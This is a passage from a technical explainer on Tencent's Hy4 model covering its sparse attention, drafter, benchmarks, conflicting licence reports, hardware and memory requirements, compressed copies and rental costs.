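The reading speedup grows with the length of the text, from about 1.25 times at 10,000 tokens to 1.82 times at 200,000. The researchers removed half the indexers from GLM-5, which is close to Hy4 in size at 744 billion parameters, and report a speedup of roughly 1.2 times.

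In the preview, Tencent kept indexers in only 21 of the 78 layers, and the other 57 reuse a selection from another layer, according to *Hy4-preview GGUF*, the card for a set of compressed copies of the preview. That is close to the one-in-four setting in the table. An indexer in every fourth layer, starting with the first, would give 20, so Tencent's spacing must be somewhat uneven. Local Model Watch also lists IndexCache for the final model, but not the number of layers that use it.

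If all 78 layers had an indexer, they would score about 43 trillion pairs of tokens at the full window length. The model's 21 indexers score about 11.5 trillion, which is still 69 times as many pairs as the main attention processes per head across all 78 layers. A million-token window is practical because the work that still grows with the square of the length consists of small operations that take little compute, and only about a quarter of the layers do it. A very long prompt still takes much more compute than a short one.

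None of this saves much memory for the main attention, because the model has to keep an entry for every earlier token in case a later token selects it. To save memory there, the preview compresses the stored keys and values, the information that attention needs about each token, to 512 numbers per layer. According to 极客公园's *腾讯 Hy4 flash 实测* (2026), a Chinese review of the smaller model, flash's cache is one twenty-fourth the size of Hy3's and one sixth the size of Hy4's, so Hy4's must be about a quarter the size of Hy3's. If these ratios refer to texts of the same length, Hy4 can hold its window of one million tokens in about the memory Hy3 needed for 256,000.

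Other researchers have tested how much reuse lowers quality. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports results for DeepSeek-V3.2 with different shares of its indexers removed. With a quarter of the indexers left and no retraining, the score fell by 0.3 points on LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks, by 0.9 on RULER, which tests retrieval from long texts, and by 1.6 on the harder LongBench v2. All three drops are small enough to be due to chance. With only one in 32 indexers left, the LongBench v2 score fell by 29.8 points.

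If Hy4's preview behaves like DeepSeek's model, it is thus on the safe side of the point where quality collapses. The test can't rule out a modest loss, because its margin of error for LongBench v2 includes a drop of up to 4.8 points.

Shared layers also have to work with a list of tokens that another layer chose. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LatentIndex*, propose sharing the indexer's stored data instead and letting each layer make its own selection from it. On DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5, the tokens selected this way captured up to 3.28 percentage points more of the attention assigned by the full calculation than a shared list did. IndexCache therefore misses some relevant tokens, but too few to change its benchmark scores much. It is less clear whether this holds at a million tokens, because the speed tests of IndexCache stop at 200,000.

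### The image encoder

Hy4's language network can only process lists of numbers of a set length, so images must be converted into that form. A vision transformer with 1.23 billion parameters cuts each image into small squares, turns each square into a list of numbers, and uses attention between the squares to combine information across them. An adapter then converts the results into lists that the language network can process alongside those for words. Hy4 processes a video as a series of images.

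Tencent counts the encoder separately from the 770 billion parameters, and requests without images don't need it. For flash, Tencent modified an existing SigLIP2 encoder with only 0.43 billion parameters. The standard version of that encoder divides a 512-by-512-pixel image into 1,024 squares of 16 by 16 pixels.

Dividing an image this way may explain why Hy4 needed an enlarged picture to get the penguin's eye right in 智东西's Blender test. A detail that covers only a few squares gives the network little information, and enlarging the picture spreads that detail over many more squares. Cropping and enlarging the small print in a chart would probably help Hy4 read it.

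### Drafting with DFly2

To generate one token, the processor has to fetch about 49 billion parameters from memory, which for a single user usually takes longer than the arithmetic. With speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, so each pass can produce more than one token.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is" and the drafter proposes "Paris", a full stop and "It". The large model accepts "Paris" and the full stop but replaces "It" with "The", producing three tokens in one pass. With the standard rule for accepting guesses, the drafter changes only the speed, and the finished text follows the same probabilities as if the large model had generated it alone.

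The gain depends on how often the guesses are right. Tencent's example commands for the preview set the model to propose three tokens at a time. If each guess has the same chance *p* of being accepted once the earlier ones have been, a pass yields 1 + p + p² + p³ tokens on average. That is about 1.9 tokens when *p* is 50% and almost 3 when it is 80%. The real speedup is smaller because drafting takes time. In a mixture-of-experts model, the tokens being checked may also need different experts, and the processor has to fetch each of them.

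The preview used an additional layer of its own network as the drafter, with 10 billion parameters, of which 0.7 billion are active for each token. A regular expert layer has 9.7 billion parameters in its experts alone, so the drafter was evidently a complete layer with its own set of experts. Its 10 billion parameters also explain why the card for the compressed copies lists the preview's size as 780 billion parameters and Tencent's card lists it as 770 billion.

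For the final Hy4, Tencent replaced this layer with DFly2, a drafter with 3.3 billion parameters. DFly2 takes up a third as much memory but isn't necessarily faster. If it has no experts, every draft uses all 3.3 billion parameters, almost five times as many as the old layer activated. The change is worthwhile if DFly2 predicts tokens more accurately or produces several in a single step.

Flash has a smaller DFly2, with five layers and 0.85 billion parameters. 极客公园 reports that flash can write more than 150 tokens per second. Tencent reached that speed by combining drafting with 4-bit weights and faster low-level code, so the figure doesn't show how much the drafter contributed.

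### The base model's scores

Tencent's model card compares Hy4-base's scores with those of other base models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base. Local Model Watch reproduces these scores in its article on Hy4, and its earlier article on flash takes many of the same figures from flash's card. The figures for Hy4 and the DeepSeek model agree wherever the two articles overlap. All the figures come from Tencent's own evaluation.

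| Benchmark | What it tests | Hy4-base | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA | graduate-level knowledge in many fields | 62.7 | 54.8 |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 57.2 | 52.1 |
| Chinese-SimpleQA | short factual questions in Chinese | 83.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | broad academic knowledge | 73.9 | 73.4 |
| Social IQa | everyday social situations | 82.7 | 73.1 |
| U-MATH | university mathematics | 71.6 | 64.8 |
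| OCW Courses | university science problems | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| MBPP-plus | short Python programs | 74.0 | 79.1 |
| BigCodeBench | programs that use software libraries | 47.9 | 57.5 |

Hy4-base scores higher on 17 of 21 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and reading comprehension. Many of these leads mean little. On HellaSwag, where the models choose the most plausible ending for a short passage, its 0.3-point lead is nine of 3,000 questions. The leads on SuperGPQA and both versions of SimpleQA are much larger and suggest that Hy4 learned more facts in pretraining. Flash's base model scores only 37.5 on SimpleQA and Hy3 preview's scores 26.4. Both have far fewer parameters in which to store facts.

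Programming is the exception. Hy4-base scores lower than DeepSeek's model on both coding tests, and on BigCodeBench it is also about ten points below two of Tencent's other models, flash (58.8) and Hy3 preview (59.6). BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks, so that gap is far too large to be chance. Still, it would be surprising if Tencent's largest model, after so much work on its programming, were really that much worse at it than the company's model from April.

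The test format may explain why Hy4-base scores slightly above flash on MBPP-plus (74.0 to 73.7) but 11 points below it on BigCodeBench. Tencent gave the models three solved examples before each MBPP-plus question and none for BigCodeBench. Without examples, a base model may answer in the wrong form, for instance by adding more text after the solution, and lose the point even if its code is sound. If that is the cause, training on instructions should largely correct it. A developer planning to build a coding model on Hy4-base can check this fairly cheaply by repeating BigCodeBench with a few solved examples in the prompt.

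## The licence: Apache 2.0 or Tencent's own terms

Reports conflict on which licence covers Hy4. TechNode wrote on November 20 that Tencent had released the flagship under Apache 2.0. Earlier that day, Local Model Watch had listed the Hy4 base model's licence as "tencent-hy-license", the label for Tencent's own Tencent Hy License. TechNode had reported that licence for Hy4 flash on November 19. 凤凰网 confirms that Tencent also released an FP8 version of Hy4, but gives no licence for any of the files.

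Apache 2.0 lets anyone in the world run, change and sell the model. Tencent's own licences for some earlier models gave no rights to people in the European Union, so the choice of licence could decide whether a European company may use Hy4.

### Why both reports may be right

TechNode describes the flagship, which most readers would take to mean the instruct model, while Local Model Watch's entry is for the base model. Tencent may have chosen different terms for the two models, perhaps because a base model is a better starting point for a competitor's product. It doesn't seem to have done so with flash, since 凤凰网 mentions only the Tencent Hy License for that model's instruct, FP8 and base versions.

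TechNode's article on Hy4 links to GitHub, where developers mostly keep code and documentation, while its article on flash links to Hugging Face, where they download weights. If Tencent put Apache 2.0 on the GitHub repository and its own licence on the weights, Apache 2.0 would cover only the documentation and example code. DeepSeek licensed V3 this way in December 2024, with an MIT licence for the code and a separate licence for the model.

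A third possibility is that Tencent changed the label. Local Model Watch's software reads the licence from Tencent's Hugging Face account, so a typing error is unlikely, but it records only the label present when it checks. The site dates the repository to November 18, the day Tencent published flash, so the company may have copied flash's label and corrected it later. Tencent has edited a licence label before, when *Update README.md*, a change to the Hy3 preview repository, added the line "license: other" to a page that had no licence label.

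TechNode had named the Tencent Hy License a day earlier, so it is unlikely to have confused the two licences. Apache 2.0 therefore probably applies to at least part of the release, and the base model probably carried Tencent's own licence when Local Model Watch's software read the label. It is unclear whether the instruct weights are under Apache 2.0.

The licence file stored with the weights is better evidence of a download's terms than a news report or a label. A company that builds on Hy4 should keep a copy of that file and note the exact version of the repository. If the file contains Apache 2.0, Tencent can't revoke that licence by switching to another one later.

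The FP8 version's licence matters less than the base model's. If the instruct weights are under Apache 2.0, anyone may make and publish their own FP8 copy of them, whatever terms Tencent attached to its version. But nobody can recover the base model from the instruct model, so developers who need the base model have to accept its licence.

### The licences of earlier Hy models

Tencent released Hy3 preview in April under the Tencent Hy Community License. *Hy3 Preview (Tencent Hunyuan 3, 295B MoE)* (2026), a guide from the GPU rental marketplace Clore.ai, describes this licence as "Apache-style for most uses" and tells readers to check the licence file. It doesn't mention the licence's geographical limit. The final Hy3 came out in July under Apache 2.0, and a developer in the EU thanked Tencent on Hugging Face for listening to feedback and removing the restriction (ilintar, in *Thank you for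 the model and the license change!*). According to a summary of VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size*, the change removed geographical restrictions that had held back adoption.

The preview's licence probably excluded the United Kingdom and South Korea as well, since Tencent's licences from the previous year did. The licence for Hunyuan Image 3.0, an image generator, begins with a statement that it does not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea (Tencent, 2025). The licence for Hunyuan 3D 2.0, which generates 3D objects, has the same statement (Tencent, 2025). Regulation is a plausible motive, since the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and South Korea's parliament passed an AI law that December. It explains the UK's exclusion less well, because the UK had no comparable law at the time.

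These older licences had other conditions too. Anyone who used the image model to serve other people had to name the service's actual provider and state that it was not affiliated with Tencent. The 3D model's licence set additional commercial terms for companies with more than one million monthly active users.

Developers objected most to a ban on using Tencent's models to improve other companies' models. The developer CyborgPaloma called the licence "predatory" in *License...?*, a complaint on Hugging Face, and asked why Tencent bothered to compete with Alibaba's completely open Qwen-Image if nobody could use Tencent's model to improve anything except Hunyuan.

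Tencent stopped using its own licence terms with Hy3. In a later announcement, it said developers could use, adapt and deploy the model in their own environments, and it named the South Korean e-commerce company Cafe24 as a partner that would offer Hy3 to businesses. Cafe24 works directly with Tencent's cloud division, so it may not have needed the public licence, but a South Korean developer who only downloads the weights needs it.

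Hy4 preview kept Apache 2.0, as IntuitionLabs' *Tencent Hy4 Preview* (2026) also notes. Flash then broke with the practice after two models.

| Weights | Published in 2026 | Reported licence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 preview | April | Tencent Hy Community License | *Hy3 Preview (Tencent Hunyuan 3, 295B MoE)* |
| Hy3 | July | Apache 2.0 | Tencent |
| Hy4 preview | August | Apache 2.0 | IntuitionLabs |
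| Hy4 flash | November 18 | Tencent Hy License | TechNode, 凤凰网 |
| Hy4 flash base | November 18 | Tencent Hy License | Local Model Watch |
| Hy4 flagship | November 20 | Apache 2.0 | TechNode |
| Hy4 base | November 20 | Tencent Hy License | Local Model Watch |

### What Apache 2.0 grants and requires

The Apache Software Foundation published Apache 2.0 in 2004 for ordinary software. The licence includes a worldwide, free and irrevocable copyright grant that lets anyone copy the work, change it, publish it and license it to others. It also includes a patent grant that lets people make, use and sell the work without infringing its contributors' patents. Many companies therefore prefer Apache 2.0 to shorter licences such as MIT, which does not mention patents.

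The patent grant covers only patents that a contributor can license and that its contribution would necessarily infringe. This limit could matter for Hy4 because its attention system combines a method from DeepSeek with one from researchers at Tsinghua University and Z.ai. If any of them holds a patent on its method, Tencent's licence offers no protection against a claim.

Anyone who files a patent suit over the work loses the patent grant. If a company sues a rival that hosts Hy4, claiming that the model's built-in drafter infringes the company's patent on speculative decoding, it loses its licence to Tencent's patents in Hy4 on the day it files. It keeps the copyright grant, so it may still copy the files, but Tencent could sue it for using any method in them that Tencent has patented. A suit over an unrelated product would not end the patent licence.

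The licence's main conditions apply to people who pass on copies. *OPEN SOURCE SOFTWARE NOTICE*, a file on GitCode that reproduces the licence text, lists four:

1. Give every recipient a copy of the licence.
2. Mark changed files with a prominent notice.
3. Keep the existing copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices in the source form.
4. If the work comes with a file called NOTICE, pass on the attributions in it.

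These rules are somewhat awkward to apply to a model. A programmer who fixes a bug may change two files and can put a comment at the top of each, but fine-tuning can change every weight file, and nobody reads those files directly. The safetensors format, which Tencent uses for the base model, allows a short note in each file's header, but developers usually describe their changes in the model card.

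Apache 2.0 does not require anyone to publish their modifications. It doesn't limit the number of users or what people do with the model's output, so they may use that output to train another model. But it gives no right to use Tencent's trademarks beyond describing where the model came from, and it provides no warranty.

### The Tencent Hy License

The name is the same as that of Hy3 preview's licence without the word "Community", but the terms may still differ. The November reports describe the new licence only in outline. According to 凤凰网, developers may deploy flash, fine-tune it and build applications with it. That is more than a research-only licence would allow, which suggests that ordinary commercial use is possible.

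A licence can grant all three permissions and still exclude users across a whole continent. The table lists the restrictions to look for in the new text, based on Tencent's older licences.

| Subject | Apache 2.0 | Tencent's older community licences |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | worldwide | not the EU, the UK or South Korea |
| Number of users | no limit | additional terms above one million a month (3D model) |
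| Hosting for others | allowed | provider must identify itself and disclaim affiliation with Tencent (image model) |
| Improving other models | allowed | only Tencent's own |

The new licence does not necessarily repeat any of these. Tencent had removed its geographical limits only four months earlier, to praise from developers, so it had reason not to bring them back. But it could have kept Apache 2.0 for flash if it had been content with those terms, so the new licence probably contains at least one restriction or obligation that Apache 2.0 lacks.

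The only hint about how the licence treats benchmarks comes from Local Model Watch, a Japanese site that runs some models itself and publishes the measurements. Its articles on flash and Hy4 both have a heading for measurements it did not make because of the licence. The licence may ban publishing test results or limit use of the model's output, or the site may avoid testing models whose licences it considers risky. A territorial restriction is a less likely reason, since the older licences did not exclude Japan.

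It is also uncertain how far Tencent could enforce such restrictions. In some countries, copyright may not protect the weights because a training program calculates them. Tencent would then have to rely more on contract law. Its older licences ask users to click to agree, but someone who received the files from a third party might argue that they never agreed. Few companies would want to build a product on that argument.

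### A European start-up

Under Apache 2.0, a start-up in Lisbon could use Hy4 to read photographed invoices and sell the service to accountants. It could charge what it likes without paying Tencent, and keep its fine-tuned weights secret. If it gave a customer a copy of the model to run on the customer's own machines, it would have to include the licence and notices. If Hy4 misread an invoice, the start-up couldn't expect compensation from Tencent.

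If the weights are under the Tencent Hy License, the start-up first has to check whether the licence applies in Portugal. If it does, the start-up's product looks like the kind of application 凤凰网 describes, although other conditions may apply. If Tencent has restored the old exclusion, the start-up has no permission to use the weights, regardless of its size or whether it credits Tencent.

Renting Hy4 from an American provider might not solve the problem, since the start-up would still be using the model in the EU. If it used Tencent's own cloud service, that service's contract would apply instead. Hy4 preview is available under Apache 2.0, but it can't read images, so it would be of little use for photographed invoices.

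### A US inference provider

Under Apache 2.0, hosting a model normally doesn't count as distributing it, because customers receive only the output. The conditions on distribution, such as including a copy of the licence, apply once the provider gives a customer the model files, for instance by letting them download a version of Hy4 that they fine-tuned on its platform.

Under the Tencent Hy License, permission to build applications may not include selling direct access to the model, which would compete with Tencent's own TokenHub service. If the licence only requires the hosting provider to identify itself, as the image model's licence did, compliance is easy. A threshold of one million monthly users would be harder to comply with, because a provider often doesn't know how many people use its customers' apps and would have to find out whether those people count toward the threshold.

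Together AI's hosting of Hy4 doesn't establish which licence applies. Apache 2.0 would allow hosting, but the Tencent Hy License may allow it too, or Together AI could have a separate agreement with Tencent.

### A researcher with the base model

A researcher who wants to fine-tune Hy4-base can't rely on TechNode's report, because the only licence reported specifically for that model is Tencent's own. If its terms match those that 凤凰网 describes for flash, fine-tuning is allowed. The researcher still needs to know whether they may publish the resulting weights and under which licence. Apache 2.0 allows publication and lets the researcher set different terms for their own changes.

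The researcher's next steps may cause more difficulty than the fine-tuning, for example if they use the tuned model to write 100,000 worked solutions and train another company's small model on them. Apache 2.0 permits this, but Tencent's older community licences banned using its models to improve other companies' models. A researcher who wants to compare Hy4-base with its rivals should also check first for a clause that restricts publishing benchmark results.

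The territorial exclusion may also affect researchers at European universities, even if their work is non-commercial. In the older licences, the exclusion came at the start, applied to the whole agreement and had no exception for research. If the new licence has the same exclusion, a researcher who doesn't need a base model could fine-tune Hy3 or Hy4 preview instead, since both are under Apache 2.0.

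## The hardware needed to run Hy4

A developer who is allowed to use Hy4's weights still needs a machine that can hold them. Each token uses only 49 billion parameters, but the machine must have access to all 770 billion.

A server could in principle keep the experts on disk and load them as the router picks them, but this would be slow. Each token uses eight routed experts in each of 77 layers, which total about 23 billion parameters, or 23 GB at one byte each. A fast solid-state drive reads roughly 7 GB per second, so each token would take more than three seconds. The built-in memory of a current data-centre graphics processor (GPU) delivers several terabytes per second and could supply the same data in a few milliseconds. Disks are even less practical for serving many users at once. If the router picks experts independently for 100 tokens, those tokens together need about 96% of the experts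 in every layer.

### From parameters to gigabytes

BF16 takes two bytes per parameter, so 770 billion parameters need 1.54 TB. The preview's BF16 download is 1.56 TB, which includes 0.02 TB for the 10-billion-parameter drafter.

FP8 takes one byte per parameter, which gives 770 GB. The files for Tencent's preview should be slightly larger, because they use a variant called MXFP8, which adds a one-byte scale factor for every 32 weights. The SGLang developers' guide to the preview lists them at about 760 GB, probably because it uses gibibytes (GiB), which are 7% larger than gigabytes. The estimates for whole machines below use the 760 GB figure, so they are a little optimistic.

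BF16 can represent 128 different values between 1 and 2, while the usual kind of FP8 can represent only eight. The scale factors help by fitting FP8's limited set of values to the range of each group of weights, and many of the rounding errors cancel out when the model adds thousands of products.

### The KV cache

Besides the weights, the server's memory holds a KV cache, which stores the keys and values of every earlier token. The attention steps use these to generate each new token, and recalculating them every time would be far too slow. The cache grows with every token of prompt and answer.

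According to the SGLang guide, the preview uses about 95 KB of cache per token. For each token, each of the 78 layers stores 512 numbers for the compressed keys and values and 64 that encode the token's position. At two bytes per number, these take up 90 KB. The indexers' keys account for much of the rest.

The compression reduces the memory needed for a full window of 1,048,576 tokens from over 5 TB to about 100 GB. Without it, each layer would store 256 numbers for the key and 256 for the value in each of its 64 attention heads, and a single token would take 5.1 MB.

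But all the heads share the compressed entries, so a server can't easily split the cache by head among its GPUs. In the guide's standard setup, every GPU holds a complete copy of the cache, so going from eight GPUs to sixteen halves the weights on each one but leaves its cache the same size. SGLang can also assign different requests to different GPUs for the attention steps, which avoids the copies, but its developers still treat this as experimental for Hy4.

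### Which machines are large enough

Eight GPUs with 80 GB each, a common server configuration, have 640 GB in total and can't hold even the FP8 weights. Eight GPUs with 141 GB each have 1,128 GB. The weights take up 95 GB on each GPU, leaving 46 GB, enough for roughly 480,000 tokens of cache before any overheads.

The usual 141 GB GPU is Nvidia's H200, however, and it can't run the preview's FP8 files in SGLang, because SGLang's code for that format requires the newer Blackwell generation. H200 owners have to use the BF16 files on sixteen GPUs in two machines. That also comes to about 95 GB of weights per GPU, but the guide puts the real capacity at roughly 260,000 tokens, a little over half the simple estimate. About 21 GB per GPU therefore goes to other things, such as working memory.

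The table compares the guide's recommended context lengths with the same simple estimate. B200 and B300 are Blackwell GPUs.

| GPUs | Weights | Left per GPU | Tokens before overheads | Recommended context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × H200, 141 GB | BF16 | 46 GB | 480,000 | 131,072 |
| 8 × B200, 192 GB | FP8 | 97 GB | about 1 million | 262,144 |
| 16 × B200, 192 GB | BF16 | 97 GB | about 1 million | 262,144 |
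| 4 × B300, 288 GB | FP8 | 98 GB | about 1 million | 262,144 |
| 8 × B300, 288 GB | BF16 | 100 GB | about 1 million | 262,144 |

None of these setups comes with a recommendation for the full context window. With eight GPUs and FP8 weights, each GPU would need about 95 GB for weights, 100 GB for the cache and perhaps 21 GB for the rest. The total of 216 GB is too much for a B200 but fits easily on a B300. Four B300s aren't enough, because the weights would take 190 GB on each and leave too little room for everything else.

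vLLM's *Hy4-preview Usage Guide* supports this estimate with a test on eight of AMD's MI355X GPUs, which also have 288 GB each. The FP8 version started with the full window and had room for 1.21 requests of maximum length. A machine with 2.3 TB of GPU memory can thus serve one user with a million-token prompt, or about 120 users with 10,000 tokens each.

On eight MI325Xs, an older AMD GPU, the FP8 weights took 109 GiB (117 GB) per GPU. That is well above an eighth of the files' total size, probably because each GPU keeps full copies of some parts. Converting the experts to BF16 while loading raised memory use to 196 GiB per GPU and slowed output. The score on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, was 96.8% either way. The matching scores confirm that the FP8 code works, but they don't measure how much accuracy is lost by using FP8, because converting rounded weights back to a larger format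 doesn't restore the lost digits.

Owners of Huawei chips have fewer options because the documentation for running Tencent's preview on them covers only the Atlas A3 series. It describes this support as an early version, with work on speed and reliability still under way.

### The final model's additional parts

All these figures are for the preview. The final Hy4's language network has the same number of parameters, so its weights take the same space, and its cache is probably about the same size. Going by the sizes Local Model Watch lists, the image encoder needs another 2.5 GB in BF16 and the new drafter 6.6 GB.

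The preview's larger drafter took 20 GB in BF16, so the final model needs about 11 GB less in that format, even though it can process images. In FP8, the two versions need almost the same amount of memory. If every GPU holds its own copy of both parts, they use 9 GB on each, enough for about 95,000 tokens of cache. Images and video also take up space in the context window, so a user who sends many screenshots fills the cache faster.

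### Starting a server

Tencent provides vLLM and SGLang instructions for the final Hy4, as TechNode reports. The preview's instructions show what the process involves. An operator downloads a ready-made package with the right version of vLLM and starts it with a single command, which also fetches the weights. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the FP8 files take about an hour and three quarters. The command's main settings are these:

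| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `--tensor-parallel-size` | 8 | splits the model over eight GPUs |
| `--attention-backend` | `FLASHMLA_SPARSE` | selects the low-level code for sparse attention |
| `--speculative-config` | 3 tokens | has the drafter propose three tokens at a time |
| `--reasoning-parser` | `hy_v4` | separates the reasoning from the answer |
| `--tool-call-parser` | `hy_v4` | turns the model's tool calls into a standard format |

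The first setting cuts each expert into eight slices instead of putting whole experts on different GPUs, so an expert with an internal width of 2,048 becomes eight pieces with a width of 256. Every GPU works on every token, and the GPUs add up their partial results, normally twice per layer. With 78 layers, that makes 156 exchanges per pass through the network, so the GPUs need very fast connections.

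Two networked machines are at a disadvantage here. Putting the first half of the model's layers on one machine and the second half on the other would need much less communication, but SGLang doesn't support this for the preview. When SGLang's developers published the guide, they had tested the single-machine setups end to end but not yet the two-machine ones.

SGLang selects its sparse-attention code automatically and offers two recipes. One turns on the drafter for fast replies and would suit a chatbot with few simultaneous users. The other is for large batches, such as a million invoices processed overnight, and turns the drafter off because a busy GPU has no spare capacity to check guesses that may be wrong.

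The server accepts requests in OpenAI's format and returns the reasoning and the answer in separate fields. Tencent recommends setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, to 0.9. Users can turn off reasoning for a request by setting `reasoning_effort` to `no_think`.

The SGLang guide also warns that when many users send very long prompts, the first token can take more than 30 seconds to arrive. Many programs time out after 30 seconds by default, so the delay could look like a crash. The developers suggest waiting up to 300 seconds.

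An operator can't run the final Hy4 just by changing the model's name in these commands. The drafter settings refer to a layer that the final model no longer has, and SGLang's server for the preview rejects any request that contains an image.

### Compressed copies of the preview

Quantization can shrink a model well below one byte per parameter. The card *Hy4-preview GGUF* describes two copies this small from Tencent's compression project, AngelSlim. They are in GGUF, a file format for running models on smaller machines. They require the program llama.cpp, and the user has to add Tencent's changes to its code first.

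The larger copy is 435 GiB (467 GB) and averages 4.86 bits per weight. It fits on the server with eight 80 GB GPUs, which can't hold the FP8 version, and leaves about 170 GB of GPU memory free.

The smaller copy is 213.66 GiB (229 GB), so two 141 GB GPUs can hold it. Although it is labeled "1-bit", it averages 2.38 bits per weight. In its most compressed parts, each group of four weights contains exactly one zero, and the other three weights are plus or minus a shared value. The zero can be in any of four positions and the other weights can have eight combinations of signs, so there are 32 possible groups, and five bits are enough to identify one. A 16-bit scale for every 256 weights brings the total to 1.3125 bits per weight.

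In 29 layers, Tencent uses this format for two of the three matrices in each expert. In the other 48 expert layers, the same two matrices get about two bits per weight. The third matrix gets more, about three bits in most layers and about four in the last three, because its errors go straight into the running totals that later layers use. The indexers keep at least eight bits per weight. They take up only 0.21 GiB, and choosing the wrong tokens would spoil the attention step however precise the rest was.

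The developers also improved how the scales are set. The original method based each scale on the largest weight in a group of 256, so a single outlier could distort the others. The new method chooses the scale that minimizes the total error, which cut the weighted squared error by 89.7% in a test on 1,200 rows of expert weights.

That test measured errors in the weights, not in the model's answers, and the card gives no benchmark scores for either copy. An anonymous web page, *Tencent Compresses Hy4-Preview Model to 200GB GGUF with 98% Performance Retained*, doesn't name the test behind its figure, so users can't rely on it. An average loss of 2% could also hide a much larger loss on long programming tasks, where one early mistake can ruin the result.

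The compressed copy is also slow. On eight of Nvidia's H20 GPUs, it processed 205 prompt tokens per second and generated about 20. At that rate, a prompt of 100,000 tokens would take eight minutes to process before the answer starts. The wait would probably be longer, since the measurement used prompts of only 512 tokens. The file is best kept on a local disk, because the developers saw it load at only about 12 MB per second over a network drive. At that speed, the smaller copy would take more than five hours to load.

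Tencent doesn't seem to have published GGUF copies of the final Hy4. Copies made in the same way would be about the same size, but the software would also have to support the image encoder.

### Hy4 flash on a desktop computer

Most people without a server are better off with Hy4 flash. Its original weights take 410 GiB, but on November 25 Tencent published compressed versions as small as 126 GiB, according to TechNode's *Tencent brings Hy4 flash to desktop computers with quantized model release* (2026). Unlike the preview's copies, these versions include an image encoder.

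Flash has an unusual design that suits small machines. Local Model Watch lists 63.5 billion of Flash's roughly 220 billion parameters under "Engram", a table from which the model looks up a few entries for each token. The computer doesn't calculate with the other entries, so most of the table can stay on disk.

This explains how a 145 GiB version called Q3_K can run on a MacBook-class M5 Max chip with 128 GB of memory. If the table takes one byte per parameter, the remaining weights come to about 92 GB and fit. The same calculation for the smallest version leaves about 71 GB, too much for a Mac mini with 64 GB, so Tencent's program Strata loads experts from the disk as needed. This would be impractical for Hy4 itself, but flash uses a quarter as many parameters per token, and the compression makes each expert smaller still.

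| Computer | Version | Context in tokens | Writing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mac mini, M4 Pro, 64 GB | with Strata | 8,000 | 17 tokens/s |
| Mac with M5 Max, 128 GB | Q3_K | 32,000 | 47 tokens/s |
| Nvidia DGX Spark, 128 GB | 4-bit | 16,000 | 33 tokens/s |
| Mac Studio, M3 Ultra, 256 GB | 4-bit | 1,000 | 28 tokens/s |
| Mac Studio, M3 Ultra, 256 GB | 4-bit | 128,000 | 24 tokens/s |

The first three speeds come from Tencent. The Mac Studio results come from an outside benchmark site and appear in RigBase's *Best home rig for Hy4 Flash*, a collection of speeds measured on home computers. The Mac Studio ran without the drafter, which partly explains why it was slower than the M5 Max. On the M5 Max, a 4-bit version generated 44 to 48 tokens per second with the drafter and 37 without it, although the context lengths differed.

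All of these are faster than most people read, so the wait for the first word matters more. The M5 Max processes a 32,000-token prompt at about 520 tokens per second, which takes about a minute. The Mac Studio needs about four minutes for 128,000 tokens. Memory is less of a limit at these lengths, because Flash's cache is a sixth the size of Hy4's and works out at roughly 2 GB for 128,000 tokens.

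Tencent's tests found that compression reduced the model's quality very little. 凤凰网 reports that Q3_K stayed within 0.4 points of the original on four benchmarks. On DeepSWE v1.1, a software engineering test, the score fell from 64.6 to 64.3. One of the 4-bit versions for the DGX Spark lost 0.1 points on a presentation-making test.

These results don't apply to the compressed preview. Despite its name, Q3_K averages about 5.6 bits per weight, more than twice as many as the preview's smaller copy uses. 凤凰网 also gives no score for flash's smallest version, the one most likely to attract owners of a 64 GB Mac mini.

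### Renting a machine or paying per token

Few companies will buy eight B200s just to try Hy4, but they can rent them by the hour. Rental prices vary a lot by provider and contract length, so the estimates below assume three rates. They compare the rent with Tencent's regular prices of $0.834 per million input tokens and $2.501 per million output tokens. With three input tokens for every output token, Tencent's average price is $1.25 per million tokens.

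| Assumed price per GPU-hour | Eight GPUs, per hour | Eight GPUs, per month | Break-even volume per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $24 | $17,520 | 14 billion tokens |
| $5 | $40 | $29,200 | 23 billion tokens |
| $8 | $64 | $46,720 | 37 billion tokens |

At $5 per GPU-hour, the company would have to process about 8,900 tokens per second, day and night, to break even, including about 2,200 output tokens. With the overheads estimated above, eight B200s have room for roughly 800,000 tokens of cache, or 100 conversations of 8,000 tokens. Each conversation would then have to produce 22 tokens per second continuously. That seems achievable on this hardware, but only if requests are always waiting.

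An office with normal working hours has no such queue. If its staff use the model for eight hours each weekday, the machine is idle more than three quarters of the time and would have to process about 37,000 tokens per second while in use. Renting by the hour helps with batch jobs, since the company can return the machine when the job is done, but the machine still has to process 32 million tokens in each hour the company pays for.

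Tencent's half-price offer, which runs until the end of 2026, doubles every break-even volume in the table. Its low price for repeated input, $0.042 per million tokens, also raises the break-even volume. An AI agent sends much the same context again at every step. If 90% of the input is repeated, the average price falls to $0.72 and the break-even volume at $5 per GPU-hour rises to 41 billion tokens. A company's own server can also reuse repeated input, which would raise its capacity but not lower its rent.

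For most users, running Hy4 themselves costs more than paying per token, even before the salary of someone to look after the server. Paying per token is also cheaper on a small scale. A Mac mini that runs flash nonstop for a month writes about 45 million tokens, which would cost $112 at the regular price of the larger Hy4. Running Hy4 themselves makes sense mainly for organizations that need the privacy and control of having their own copy.

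## Hy4 on Together AI and the company's two tests

Customers can pay per token for Hy4 through Together AI instead of Tencent. Together AI hosts open-weight models, rents out graphics processors, and trains and fine-tunes models for customers. It offers Hy4 as a "serverless" model, meaning many customers share the same machines and each pays only for the tokens it uses, with no minimum. The image in Together AI's announcement has an identifier with a creation time of 00:21 UTC on November 20, so the company was ready at about the time the weights came out.

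### Price and limits

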